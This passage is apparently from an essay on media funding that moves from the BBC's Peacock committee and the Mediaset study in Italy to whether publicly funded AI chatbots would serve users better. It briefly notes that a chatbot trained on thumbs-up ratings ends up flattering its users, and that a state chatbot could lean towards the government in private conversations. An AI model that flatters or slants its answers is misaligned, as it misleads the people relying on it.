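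In 1985 Margaret Thatcher's government asked a committee under the economist Alan Peacock whether the BBC should carry advertisements. The committee advised against it in 1986, though many had expected it to say yes. It thought that viewers were the best judges of their own interests, but that advertising served those interests badly. Advertisers pay for the number of people watching, so a programme with a million viewers earns no more if they love it than if they just leave it on. The committee wanted viewers eventually to pay for programmes directly, which new technology would make possible.

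Peacock's remedy deals with how strongly people want something, but not with present bias. People at least decide on a monthly subscription in advance, when they are calmer, but it doesn't stop them from watching a fourth episode at midnight. The committee also proposed a council to give grants for programmes that people might support as citizens even if too few would pay for them as viewers.

### What happened when Italy got entertainment television

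In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), the economists Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei studied what happens when people gain a more enjoyable alternative to public television. In the early 1980s Silvio Berlusconi's channels, later called Mediaset, spread across Italy. They showed films, soap operas, cartoons and game shows, with almost no news or educational programmes. Some towns received them several years before others, partly because hills blocked the signal, so the researchers could compare similar towns that got the channels at different times.

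People who had access to Berlusconi's Mediaset channels as children did worse on literacy and numeracy tests as adults and took less interest in civic life. Towns with early access also gave his party about one percentage point more of the vote when he entered politics in 1994, and the difference lasted for five elections. The channels had no news programmes in those early years, so the effect wasn't simply due to propaganda. Among older people, later loyalty to Mediaset's news may explain part of it.

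Welfare here means skills and civic engagement, which is an external standard rather than the viewers' own. The study doesn't measure whether viewers enjoyed their evenings more, and they may well have. A vote for Berlusconi also doesn't show that someone's life went badly. The test scores are harder to dismiss, because few parents would, on reflection, choose lower literacy for their children, and children are the viewers least able to judge whether the entertainment is worth the lost skills.

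The study is sometimes taken as a case for public broadcasting, but it also shows a limit to what public broadcasting can do. Families who gained Mediaset could still watch the more educational programmes on RAI, the public broadcaster, which were free to anyone with a television, but many people stopped watching them.

### Would publicly funded AI do better?

Several governments and researchers want AI that doesn't depend on sales or advertising. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued since 2023 that governments should build models as a public option. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released one, Apertus, in September 2025, along with its training data and methods. A California law passed that year set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others.

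Public funding would remove the commercial incentive to lengthen conversations, and a public developer could publish the results of long trials that a company might not release. Public funding would not stop a well-meaning developer from misreading its users, as the platform in Kleinberg's model does. Public engineers who trained a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings would also end up with one that flatters. They might also face a milder version of the commercial pressure, because a minister asked to renew the budget will want to know how many people use the chatbot.

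A public chatbot's most likely failure seems to be low use. It would compete with products backed by hundreds of billions of dollars, and the people most attached to a companion chatbot that flatters them have the least reason to switch. The BBC recovered its audience by being good at entertainment, and a public chatbot would have to be good at the routine tasks people use ChatGPT for, such as fixing a spreadsheet. Even with a small share of the market, it could be useful in places such as schools or clinics, where somebody other than the user chooses the software.

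Political control is the more serious danger. During the General Strike of 1926, Reith wrote in his diary that ministers knew "they can trust us not to be really impartial". Italy's parties divided RAI's channels among themselves for years. Durante and the economist Brian Knight found that news on its main channel moved to the right after Berlusconi won the 2001 election. Viewers could notice the shift and change channel, and some did. A chatbot that leaned towards the government in millions of private conversations would be harder to detect. The worry is a current one, because an American executive order of July 2025 tells federal agencies to buy only models that meet the administration's idea of ideological neutrality.

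A government can stop funding a public broadcaster. In July 2025 Congress cancelled $1.1 billion it had already approved for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which then shut down. The BBC's licence fee is more secure because the government sets it for several years at a time, but ministers still use each negotiation to press for changes.

This record gives more support to public computing for researchers, and to small public models with a definite use, than to a state rival to ChatGPT. Peacock's council suggests another option, a public fund that could pay any developer, private or not, to build the kind of chatbot the market undersupplies, such as one that challenges people about their quarrels. The fund would renew a grant only if users were better off some months later. It would cost far less than training a leading model, and a minister would find it harder to shape what all the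 chatbots said if the grants went to several competing developers. The fund would need the power to publish its results even when they embarrassed the government funding it.
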